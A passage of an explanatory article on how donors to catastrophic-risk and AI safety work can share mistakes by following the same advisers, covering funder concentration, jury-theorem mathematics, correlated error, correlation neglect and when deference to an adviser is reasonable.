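# Shared mistakes among coordinated donors in catastrophic risk funding

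## Who funds work on catastrophic risk and who advises them

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic, nuclear war or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Private donors pay for much of the research, training and policy work meant to reduce such risks. Few of them have time to study the subject themselves, so they turn to advisers, often the same ones because the field is small. A common adviser is a person or organisation whose recommendations several donors follow, so an error in its advice can lead many donors to make the same mistake.

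Suppose ten donors each have $10 million to spend on pandemic preparedness. They could pay for faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air that slows the spread of airborne disease, or both. All ten ask the same adviser, who has a low opinion of the air-cleaning work, so they spend the whole $100 million on vaccines. If the adviser is wrong about clean air, nobody can find out, because no group has the money to run a trial in schools or offices whose results might change the adviser's mind.

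If the ten donors instead judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing clean air, three will get it wrong on average. The chance that all ten do is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If they all follow one adviser with the same 30% chance of error, the chance that all ten are wrong is 30%. Sharing an adviser doesn't change the average number of mistaken donors, but it means that either all ten are wrong or none are. Real donors fall somewhere between the two cases, since people who have never shared an adviser may still have read the same books.

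### Mistakes and bad luck

A shared strategic mistake is a wrong judgment about which approach to fund, adopted by many donors at once. If the ten donors were wrong to leave out clean air, they made such a mistake even if every vaccine grant was well chosen and well run. A single bad grant is a different problem. If one of the ten backs a vaccine laboratory whose director cannot run it, the damage is mostly limited to that grant.

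A sound bet can also fail. If a vaccine project has a one-in-five chance of working and would be worth ten times its cost if it did, the expected return is twice the cost, so a sensible donor would fund it. A donor who makes five independent bets of this kind has about a one-in-three chance of seeing them all fail (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a record with no successes is weak evidence of bad judgment.

To prove that donors made a mistake rather than had bad luck, a critic has to show that evidence the donors had when they decided, or could easily have obtained, favoured the approach they neglected. It is not enough that the approach later turned out to matter. By the same standard, a careless decision was still a mistake even if it happened to end well.

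### From donor to grantee

Money usually takes several steps to reach a project, and at each handover someone else's judgment can replace the donor's. For example, an engineer who wants to give away $5 million of shares in an AI company may first move them into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that brings an immediate tax deduction and lets the donor propose grants later. The engineer can then ask an adviser for a list of projects and support them directly, or give the money to a pooled fund, which spends several donors' money under one strategy. The person or organisation that chooses the projects is the grantmaker, and the organisation that receives the money is the grantee. Some grantees pass part of it on in smaller grants.

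Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches causes, recommends grants and advises donors. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Most of that money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Good Ventures sometimes declines grants that Coefficient recommends to it.

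The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, briefly profiles the other main organisations, which are smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly designs giving strategies for wealthy donors but also runs its own funds. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a pooled fund that JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds that use a distinctive method to allocate money from Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, with 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

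In October 2025 Coefficient was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It offered anyone giving at least $250,000 a year a custom portfolio of grants or an introduction to pooled funds such as Longview's and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. It typically advised donors on their own giving then, rather than pooling their money. A month later, as part of the reorganisation that came with its new name, it set up funds by subject that outside donors can join, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026.

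Nobody has published how often those 20-odd donors follow Coefficient's suggestions. Their grants may differ from Good Ventures' own, because Coefficient sends outside donors some projects that Good Ventures will not support, including certain conservative policy groups. Still, one team puts together all the portfolios, so a project that the team has overlooked or underrated will probably be missing from every one of them.

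### How concentrated the money is

Published estimates of funders' shares of AI safety funding differ, mostly because they measure different things. The *AI safety funder bulletin* has the fullest recent breakdown, which covers eleven funders, though it describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The percentages below are its entries divided by the total for each year, roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

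| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 5% | 50 | 3% |

The 72% is Coefficient's share of the known giving by these eleven funders, not of all money for AI safety. Coefficient's $400 million covers only published grants from two of its funds, one of which deals with catastrophic risks in general. Longview's $60 million is money it "directed", much of which other people gave on its recommendation. Some money is counted twice because a few of the listed funders give to one another.

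The 56% forecast for 2026 is doubtful. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, so the bulletin's figure can be right only if AI safety gets nearly all of the remainder, with almost nothing for animal welfare, science or pandemics (or if one of the two totals counts money that the other leaves out). If Coefficient gave AI safety $600 million instead of $1 billion, its share would drop to about 43%. The direction of change looks more reliable than the number, since Longview has grown fast and the OpenAI Foundation is new.

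Other published figures come from older data. Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled entry *Coefficient Giving* puts the funder's share at about 60% of "external funding", based on $336 million for AI safety since 2014. That is less than the bulletin's figure for 2025 alone, so the entry must be out of date or use a much narrower definition of AI safety. Coefficient Giving itself gave no percentage and said only that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the funding. It did estimate that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies a total for AI safety of between $450 million and $750 million. That range is too wide to justify quoting any share to the nearest percentage point.

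These figures count dollars, but a shared mistake comes from shared judgment. By the bulletin's numbers, about 70 of the listed funders' roughly 109 full-time staff, or 64%, work at Coefficient. Those 70 people can disagree with each other, so Coefficient's large share of the money does not imply a single shared judgment. However, a donor who follows Coefficient's advice but gives the money directly may not appear in Coefficient's row. The published data therefore don't show whether influence is more or less concentrated than money.

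### The money from the AI companies

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the listing price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) stressed that the pledge is voluntary and can be revoked. Its value also changes with the share price. Less than a month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price and gave a figure about $30 billion lower.

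Anthropic's employees may matter as much as its founders. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that the company has matched staff donations of equity, at up to three to one for early hires, and that the company says roughly half its employees take part in donation matching. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The company is also setting up its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the listing price, 5% is worth $75 billion. It is unclear how much will go to catastrophic risk. Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety research inside the company, and its example of what the fund could support is help for workers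 whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the fund would not add a decision-maker independent of Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the American rule that private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* explained. On $167 billion, 5% would be more than $8 billion. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. One of its programmes, AI resilience, covers biosecurity and the safety of AI models. It is a separate funder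 from Coefficient, but the Associated Press (2026) reported that it had hired Jacob Trefethen, who ran health grantmaking at Coefficient, to do similar work.

The usual estimate of what all this adds up to is $37 billion a year. It comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay of May 2026 whose author, an executive at the payments company Stripe, calls the method "napkin math". It adds up three pools of assets:

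- about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, which is 26% of a company then worth $850 billion;
- about $90 billion from Anthropic's founders, on the assumption that they own 13% of a company then worth $900 billion and give away 80% of that;
- about $60 billion in employees' donor-advised funds, which Ransohoff scaled up from someone else's estimate at a lower valuation.

The total is $370 billion, and Ransohoff assumes that the owners will want to spend 10% of it a year. If valuations double and the rate rises to 15%, that comes to around $100 billion a year.

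Some of these inputs have already changed. A pledge worth $112 billion implies that the founders own about 9% of Anthropic, which is a smaller share than Ransohoff assumed, but the company is now worth far more. The public benefit fund did not exist in May. The 10% is the weakest input. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of wealth the rich gave away about 1% or 1.5% a year, but allowed that the estimate could also prove far too low. At those rates $370 billion would yield $4–6 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff, because the older rates cover giving from private fortunes, and more than half of the $370 billion already belongs to a charity.

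Several people have repeated this one estimate, which could contribute to shared mistakes because readers might take it for a consensus of several estimates. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, spoke in September of roughly $40 billion a year, a figure TNW traced to Ransohoff's model. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* and Pollard both cite Ransohoff's essay.

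Whatever the true figure, it covers every cause, and only part will go to catastrophic risk, but even a small part would be enough to change the field. If 5% of $37 billion went to AI safety, it would roughly equal the total that the bulletin's funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The new donors have demanding jobs and most have no grantmaking experience, so they will want advice. Transformer lists Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as alternatives to Coefficient, and warns of groupthink if Anthropic's staff leave their decisions to Coefficient. Berger has said of the coming growth, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". The several hundred new donors could bring fresh judgments, or they could put much more money behind those of the same few advisers.

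The new donors will share a source of wealth as well as advice. A fall in AI share prices would cut many of their budgets at once, including, as TNW noted, those of groups that check the AI companies' work. This would hurt even if every donor had chosen independently and well, so it is a separate problem from a shared error of judgment, and a wider choice of advisers would not fix it.

### Why mistakes are hard to notice

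Funders of work on catastrophic risk cannot measure their results the way a charity that hands out malaria nets can. The charity can compare child deaths in places with and without the nets and learn within a few years whether its approach works. Suppose a very successful programme of grants cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of seeing no catastrophe over ten years is about 90% without the programme and 95% with it. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore likely either way, and gives almost no evidence about whether the money did any good. Someone who began with even odds that the programme worked would need about 600 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

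Funders therefore look at intermediate results. Coefficient Giving lists several: a test of AI models' hacking skills that is now a regular part of safety checks before release, a research training scheme that reports 80% of its alumni working in AI safety and security, and introductory courses that have enrolled over 4,500 people. These are real achievements, and tracking them can expose a bad grant, because a training scheme whose graduates all left the field would stand out. They are much less useful for detecting strategic mistakes, because the enrolment figures would be the same if the field were training people for the wrong kind of work.

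That leaves criticism from people who know the work, many of whom depend on the funder. A grantee who thinks the strategy is wrong risks next year's budget by saying so. Rejected applicants can speak freely, but listeners may attribute their complaints to the rejection. It is hard to know how much criticism goes unspoken for these reasons, and there are counterexamples. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, disclosed that funding in an article that raised the danger of groupthink around Coefficient. Coefficient itself asked other donors to "correct our blind spots" and admitted that it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research.

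Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. They cannot all achieve this if one funder supplies 72% of the field's money. One group can reduce its share from that funder to below half only if other groups stay well above half or new money comes in from elsewhere.

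## Correlated error and how it is measured

Placing real donors between the two extremes of the clean-air example requires a measure of correlated error, the tendency of several judges to be wrong about the same question at the same time. The usual starting point is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which gives the benchmark for how accurate a group can be when its members' errors are independent.

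### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) restates the Condorcet jury theorem for groups with an odd number of members, which cannot tie. The group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is above one half, and the members make their errors independently. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

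Members are independent, in the sense used here, if someone who already knows which option is correct learns nothing about whether one member chose wrongly from finding out that another did. Independent members can still agree most of the time, because competent people often reach the right answer separately.

If nine donors each independently have a 0.7 probability of choosing the better of two approaches to pandemic preparedness, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(9,k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k donors out of nine. For k = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 this gives 17.15%, 26.68%, 26.68%, 15.56% and 4.04%, so the majority is right about 90.1% of the time. The chance that all nine are wrong is 0.3⁹, or about 0.002%.

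Bigger groups do much better. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an upper limit on the majority's chance of error, e raised to the power −2n(p − ½)², where n is the number of members and p is each member's chance of being right. For 101 donors with p = 0.7, the limit is about 0.03%. If p is below one half, the effect reverses and a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

### Copying a leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) uses the same mathematics for juries and for machines that work as long as most of their parts do, since jurors can be wrong together just as parts can fail together. In its opinion leader model, a leader who does not vote forms a view that is right with probability p. Each juror copies the leader with probability π and otherwise decides independently, also with probability p of being right. When π = 0, the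 jurors are all independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. When π = 1, they all copy the leader, so the majority is right with probability p, no more often than a single juror.

Suppose each of the nine donors copies a common adviser with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges alone. The adviser is right 70% of the time, as is a donor judging alone. When the adviser is right, a donor is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. When the adviser is wrong, a donor can be right only by judging alone, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Each donor's overall accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.70, the same as before.

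The group is less accurate than before, although each donor is just as accurate. Given the adviser's view, the nine donors are independent of each other, so the earlier formula applies with 0.88 or 0.28 in place of 0.7. The majority is right 99.8% of the time when the adviser is right and 7.6% of the time when the adviser is wrong. Weighting the two cases gives 0.7 × 0.998 + 0.3 × 0.076 ≈ 0.721, so the majority is right about 72% of the time instead of 90%. The chance that all nine are wrong is 0.3 × 0.72⁹ ≈ 1.6%, roughly 800 times the figure for independent donors (the case where the adviser is right and all nine still err adds almost nothing).

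### From copying to correlation

The copying probability π is hard to observe, so statisticians usually work with the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 when two donors' errors are unrelated and 1 when the donors are always right or wrong together. Karge derives the link between them in a few steps. Score each donor 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two donors are both right with probability

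p[p + π(1 − p)]² + (1 − p)[p − πp]² = p² + π²p(1 − p).

Independent donors would both be right with probability p², so the covariance, which is the excess over that, is π²p(1 − p). The variance of one donor's score is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

ρ = π².

The copying probability is squared because copying links two donors only when both copy. In the example, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.88² + 0.3 × 0.28² = 0.5656. This exceeds 0.49, the probability if they were independent, by 0.0756. Dividing 0.0756 by the variance, 0.21, gives a correlation of 0.36, which is 0.6².

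This simple form applies only when the leader is exactly as accurate as the judges. If the leader is right with probability q, each judge's accuracy becomes μ = πq + (1 − π)p, and Karge's formula is ρ = π²q(1 − q) / [μ(1 − μ)]. With an adviser who is right 85% of the time, each of the nine donors would be right 79% of the time and ρ would fall to about 0.28. The majority would be right 86% of the time, well above 72% but below the 90% that the donors could reach with no adviser. An individual donor can still have good reason to follow a more accurate adviser, since that donor becomes more accurate.

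### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of a correlated group. To find it, write σ² for the variance of one judge's score. The variance of the average of n scores contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size ρσ², all divided by n², which comes to σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

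m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the nine donors, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.36) = 9/3.88, or about 2.3. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is about 2.8 here. Expanding the group to 100 donors with the same habits would raise the effective number by only about 0.4, to 2.7, whereas cutting the copying probability of the original nine from 0.6 to 0.4 would raise it by 1.6.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied this idea to expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a set of experts whose estimates have correlated errors is worth a smaller number of independent experts, and described the resulting upper limits as "remarkably low".

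The table applies the model to nine donors who are each right with probability 0.7, for different amounts of copying.

| Copying probability π | Correlation ρ | Effective number | Majority right | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 90.1% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 6.8 | 86.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.9 | 78.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 72.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 70.1% | 7.7% |
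| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 30% |

Most of the decline in the majority's accuracy occurs before π reaches 0.6, while the risk that everyone is wrong grows mostly after that point.

No good measurements of ρ exist for donors, but some exist for AI models that grade other models' work, because researchers can test those models on hundreds of questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. A panel of 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) had a correlation of 0.36, the same as in the donor example, and an effective number of 2.6.

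Kohli's models never saw each other's answers, but applying the formula ρ = π² to their correlation would imply that they copied a leader about 63% of the time. A high ρ therefore shows that judges make the same mistakes, but not why. Judges from separate organisations are not necessarily independent, since models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.39 in Kohli's test, only slightly below the 0.44 for models from the same company.

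### When a wrong leader carries the group

In a very large group the shares of right and wrong votes settle close to their expected values. If the leader is wrong, the share of right votes is (1 − π)p, so the majority goes wrong when (1 − π)p is less than ½. Rearranged, that condition is

π > 1 − 1/(2p).

In *To Lead or to be Led*, Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024) derived a more general threshold for votes among many options. Their threshold reduces to this one when there are two options. They credit Goodin and Spiekermann with an earlier threshold of the same kind.

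For p = 0.7 the threshold is about 0.29. If an adviser to a hundred donors is wrong and 20 of them copy the adviser, about 56 of the other 80 get the answer right and outvote everyone else. If 60 copy, only about 28 of the remaining 40 are right, and the majority is wrong. More competent donors can withstand only somewhat more copying. The threshold is 0.17 at p = 0.6 and 0.44 at p = 0.9, and it never exceeds one half.

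Above the threshold, the majority of a very large group is right only when the leader is, so at π = 0.6 the majority of a thousand donors would be right at most 70% of the time. Below it, Condorcet's result still holds, and the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Aksu proved a more general version, in which shared causes of error set a minimum on a group's error rate if and only if they can make the group less accurate than chance.

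### Two groups with the same correlation

ρ and p aren't enough to calculate the risk of a shared mistake. Suppose that, instead of copying at random, the nine donors all attend the adviser's briefing and adopt the adviser's view on 36% of questions, and all judge alone on the other 64%. Any two of them are both right with probability 0.36 × 0.7 + 0.64 × 0.49 = 0.5656, the same as before, so ρ is still 0.36 and the effective number is still 2.3.

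Yet with the briefings, the majority is right 0.36 × 0.7 + 0.64 × 0.901 ≈ 83% of the time, compared with 72% under scattered copying. The chance that all nine are wrong is also higher, at 0.36 × 0.3 ≈ 10.8% compared with 1.6%. A committee that decides by vote would therefore prefer the briefings, while donors who mainly want to avoid leaving a good approach unfunded would much prefer the scattered copying.

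Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, credit Serguei Kaniovski's 2010 work with showing that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine the accuracy of the majority. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem among AI judges. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%. Three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%, with an effective number of 1.4. The effective number is a good warning about how much evidence a group's agreement contains, but a poor target to maximise, because it does not measure how competent the judges are.

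### Unanimous approval as evidence

Suppose the nine donors now vote on whether a single project deserves funding. Each approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio measures how strong their approval is as evidence. It is the probability of the same vote for a good project divided by its probability for a bad one, and it depends heavily on how the donors reach their views.

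| How the donors judge | Eight of nine approve | All nine approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on every project | 377 | 2,050 |
| Copying with π = 0.6 on every project | 5.0 | 14 |
| Independently on good projects, copying with π = 0.6 on bad ones | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Copying turns nearly conclusive evidence into moderate evidence. In the bottom row, unanimous approval is even slightly weaker evidence than approval with one dissenter. Independent donors who each approve a good project 70% of the time will all approve it only 4% of the time. On a bad project the donors' decisions are correlated, so unanimous approval is fairly common if the adviser likes the project. Unanimous approval therefore suggests that the donors are copying, which they do when the project is bad.

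This can happen if a bad project that wins over all nine donors usually does so for one reason, such as a persuasive director or a flawed pilot study they have all read, while a good project has several separate merits that different donors notice. That is plausible for some grants, but nobody has measured whether donors' errors follow this pattern.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves the result in a different model, where a hidden common factor affects everyone's judgment. In its example of a nine-member committee that approves 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than eight votes in favor when errors are sufficiently more correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. When the difference is large enough, the best rule is to approve proposals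 with a middling-to-high share of votes and reject those with almost none or almost all. The correlations in the paper are between hidden scores rather than votes, so their values cannot be compared with the ρ used here.

It is unclear how often the reversal occurs in practice. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was nearly the same on good cases (about 0.58) as on bad ones (0.60), though individual pairs varied more. The reversal in the donor example also disappears if the donors copy a little on good projects too. With π = 0.3, unanimity is again the stronger evidence, at 5.4 against 3.8.

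There is good evidence for the weaker claim that unanimity means much less than it would from independent judges. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. When the nine donors copy with π = 0.6 on every question, 6.6% of their unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 0.05% without copying.

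### Correlation neglect

A donor can discount overlapping opinions only after noticing that they overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested how well people do this. Participants had money at stake as they estimated ten unknown numbers, such as the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with that of B, C or D.

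Both groups had the same information, because anyone who saw A's estimate and the averages could work out the other three estimates. But simply averaging the four messages gives A's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of the correct 25%. In one task the true number was 46,422 and A's estimate was far too low. The four original estimates averaged about 38,900, which was also roughly the median answer in the group that saw them. The four overlapping messages averaged about 25,600, and the median answer in the group that saw those was 32,000.

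Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (fully correcting for the overlap) to 1 (treating the messages as independent). The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who did not. Tripling the stakes lowered the first median only to 0.65, and participants did not improve over the ten rounds. In a market version with 144 people in each condition, the medians were 0.69 and 0.04. In a model with two types of participant, about 17% corrected for the overlap almost completely, and the other 83% neglected most of it.

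Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When intermediaries multiplied their estimates by 1.5 instead of averaging them, people corrected for the multiplication and the median score was zero. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did lowered the median for overlapping messages to 0.09, and explicit advice to work back to the original estimates lowered it to zero.

For a donor, computer A corresponds to the common adviser, and the intermediaries correspond to colleagues who have mixed the adviser's view with their own. The donor hears four opinions, but they mostly reflect the adviser's. A laboratory task with numbers is very different from a grant decision, but it was easier in one respect, because the instructions included a diagram showing who received which information. Donors rarely have such a diagram. The success of the hint suggests that it is worth asking each colleague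 where an opinion came from before counting it as independent.

### From the models to real donors

Donors each spend their own money rather than voting on a single approach, so nine donors who split five to four fund both approaches. The majority's accuracy therefore matters less than how much money reaches the better approach. If budgets are equal, that approach gets 70% of the money on average with or without copying, but the standard deviation of its share is about 15 percentage points without copying and 30 with π = 0.6. Suppose it needs money from at least three of the nine donors to get a proper trial. It would fall short about 0.4% of the time with independent donors and about 15.5% of the time with copying donors. For shared strategic mistakes, this comparison is more useful than comparing the majority's accuracy, which is 90% without copying and 72% with it.

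Unequal budgets also reduce the effective number, even when nobody copies. Let H be the sum of the squares of the donors' shares of the money. The effective number, weighted by money, is 1/[H + ρ(1 − H)], which is the earlier formula when all the shares are equal. Coefficient Giving accounted for 72% of the eleven AI safety funders' known giving in 2025. If one of the nine donors held that share and the other eight split the rest equally, the effective number would be 1.9 with fully independent donors and 1.4 with ρ = 0.36. Both figures are too low if the largest donor's staff can each direct some of the money, because the formula counts that donor as a single judge.

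The model also simplifies by assuming one leader and two options. Real donors follow several advisers and choose among many approaches. They may also copy one another in sequence, as in an information cascade, where earlier choices seem to outweigh each newcomer's own evidence.

The hardest problem is estimating ρ. Kohli's estimates became stable only from about 200 graded questions, and funders of work on catastrophic risk may have only a handful of strategic decisions whose outcome anyone can grade. With 20 graded decisions and a true correlation of 0.36, the standard error for one pair of donors would be roughly 0.2, so a 95% interval would run from about zero to above 0.7. Over that interval, a group of nine donors could have anywhere from nine effective judges to fewer than one and a half. Averaging over all 36 pairs would narrow the range only somewhat, because every pair would be graded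 on the same 20 decisions.

Overlap between two donors' lists of grants, which are often public, is weak evidence of correlated error, because donors with good judgment also agree often. Two donors who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.36, agree on 73% of questions. Two independent donors who are each right 84% of the time also agree on 73%. An outsider who doesn't know the right answers therefore can't tell from the rate of agreement whether two donors are copying or are both good judges.

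Donors could collect gradable answers faster by separately recording predictions, before they talk to each other, about things that will be known within a year or two, such as whether a grantee will hire a research director or finish a trial on time. A group that made a hundred such predictions a year would have enough to estimate ρ after two years. The estimate would apply only to questions about grantees' progress, and donors who make different mistakes about those might still share a mistaken view of which approach to fund.

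## When following the same adviser is reasonable

Correlated errors make a group of donors less reliable, but that doesn't mean any one donor should stop listening to a common adviser. Deference, which means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own, may be the best option for someone with a lot to give and little time. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The adviser knows more than the donor about what to fund.
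2. The donor can recognise this.
3. The donor's own research would add little.
4. The adviser and the donor have the same aims.

If all four are true, a donor who overrules the adviser will do worse on average.

### How well the premises hold

Full-time advisers usually know more about projects. They compare many applicants, talk to people who have worked with them and see which earlier grants went wrong. An engineer who gives away shares in the evenings can't do the same. But a good judge of vaccine laboratories may be no better than the engineer at deciding whether the money should go to vaccines or clean air. Advisers can learn from a badly run laboratory because it fails visibly, but they get almost no feedback on their choice between approaches.

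A large research staff does not guarantee informed advice. Some of the best evidence comes from proxy advisers, firms that advise shareholders how to vote at company meetings. Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, analysed over 6 million votes by 155 mutual fund families. They estimated the effect of research by comparing funds that had downloaded a company's filings before the vote with funds that had not, and the effect of advice by comparing advised with unadvised funds. Advice from Glass Lewis, the second-largest firm, generally moved votes in the same direction as research, but advice from the largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), more often moved them in the opposite direction. The funds chose whether to do research, so this was not an experiment, but the result held up in several checks for differences between funds.

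A donor can assess an adviser by reading its reasoning, talking to its critics and looking up its past predictions. Measuring its accuracy is much harder. A donor would need about 50 graded decisions to show that an adviser is right 85% of the time rather than 70% (with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), but only a handful are likely to be available. The adviser's popularity is a poor substitute for that evidence, because its other clients may have chosen it for its popularity too.

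A donor's own research may add little even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose the adviser is right 85% of the time, the donor's research is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is still right 71% of the time (0.85 × 0.3 divided by 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7). The donor should therefore follow the adviser whatever the research finds, so the research cannot improve the donor's decision. This argument does not apply to a donor with rare expertise, such as an immunologist who is more accurate than the adviser on vaccines. It also leaves out any value the research would have for other donors.

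The premise of shared aims may fail even when every donor wants to prevent pandemics, because donors differ over how much weight to give future generations, whether to fund political groups and how much risk to take. An adviser may also favour the clients who care most. Matsusaka and Shu offer suggestive evidence that the proxy adviser ISS slanted its recommendations towards socially responsible investors, who wanted to influence the votes of its less attentive customers. An adviser that depends on one large donor could similarly drift towards that donor's views, perhaps without noticing.

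### What the group loses

The nine donors from the earlier examples are each right 70% of the time, independently of the others. In this example, they also have an adviser who is right 85% of the time. Some donors defer completely to the adviser, and the rest judge alone.

| Donors who defer | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 92.2% |
| 2 | 92.3% |
| 3 | 90.4% |
| 4 | 87.3% |
| 5 or more | 85.0% |

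The majority vote becomes more accurate when one or two donors follow the adviser, because the adviser's better judgment then enters the vote. When four follow, the vote is already less accurate than it would be with no adviser. Each donor who follows the adviser still goes from 70% to 85% accuracy, so donors who care only about their own accuracy will all do so. The majority vote is then five percentage points less accurate than it would be without the adviser.

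The donors could do better than in any row of the table by first judging alone and then counting the adviser's view as two extra votes. The group would then be right 93.8% of the time. Two votes is about the right weight because the best rule weights independent judges by the logarithm of their odds of being right, which is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for the adviser and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for each donor.

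How much better the adviser must be before all nine should defer depends on what they want from their money:

| Aim | Adviser must be right more than |
|---|---|
| Raise the average share of money that reaches the better approach | 70% |
| Have a majority back the better approach | 90.1% |
| Have at least three of the nine back it, enough for a proper trial | 99.6% |

An adviser who is right 85% of the time meets only the lowest of these standards. The accuracy an adviser needs to match a majority of donors also depends on the donors' ability, dropping to 73% if each donor is right 60% of the time and rising to 98% if each is right 80% of the time. All these figures assume that the donors would otherwise err independently. If they already share errors, as in the opinion leader model with a correlation of 0.36, their majority is right only 72% of the time, and following the 85% adviser would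 be a clear improvement.

### When advice replaces research

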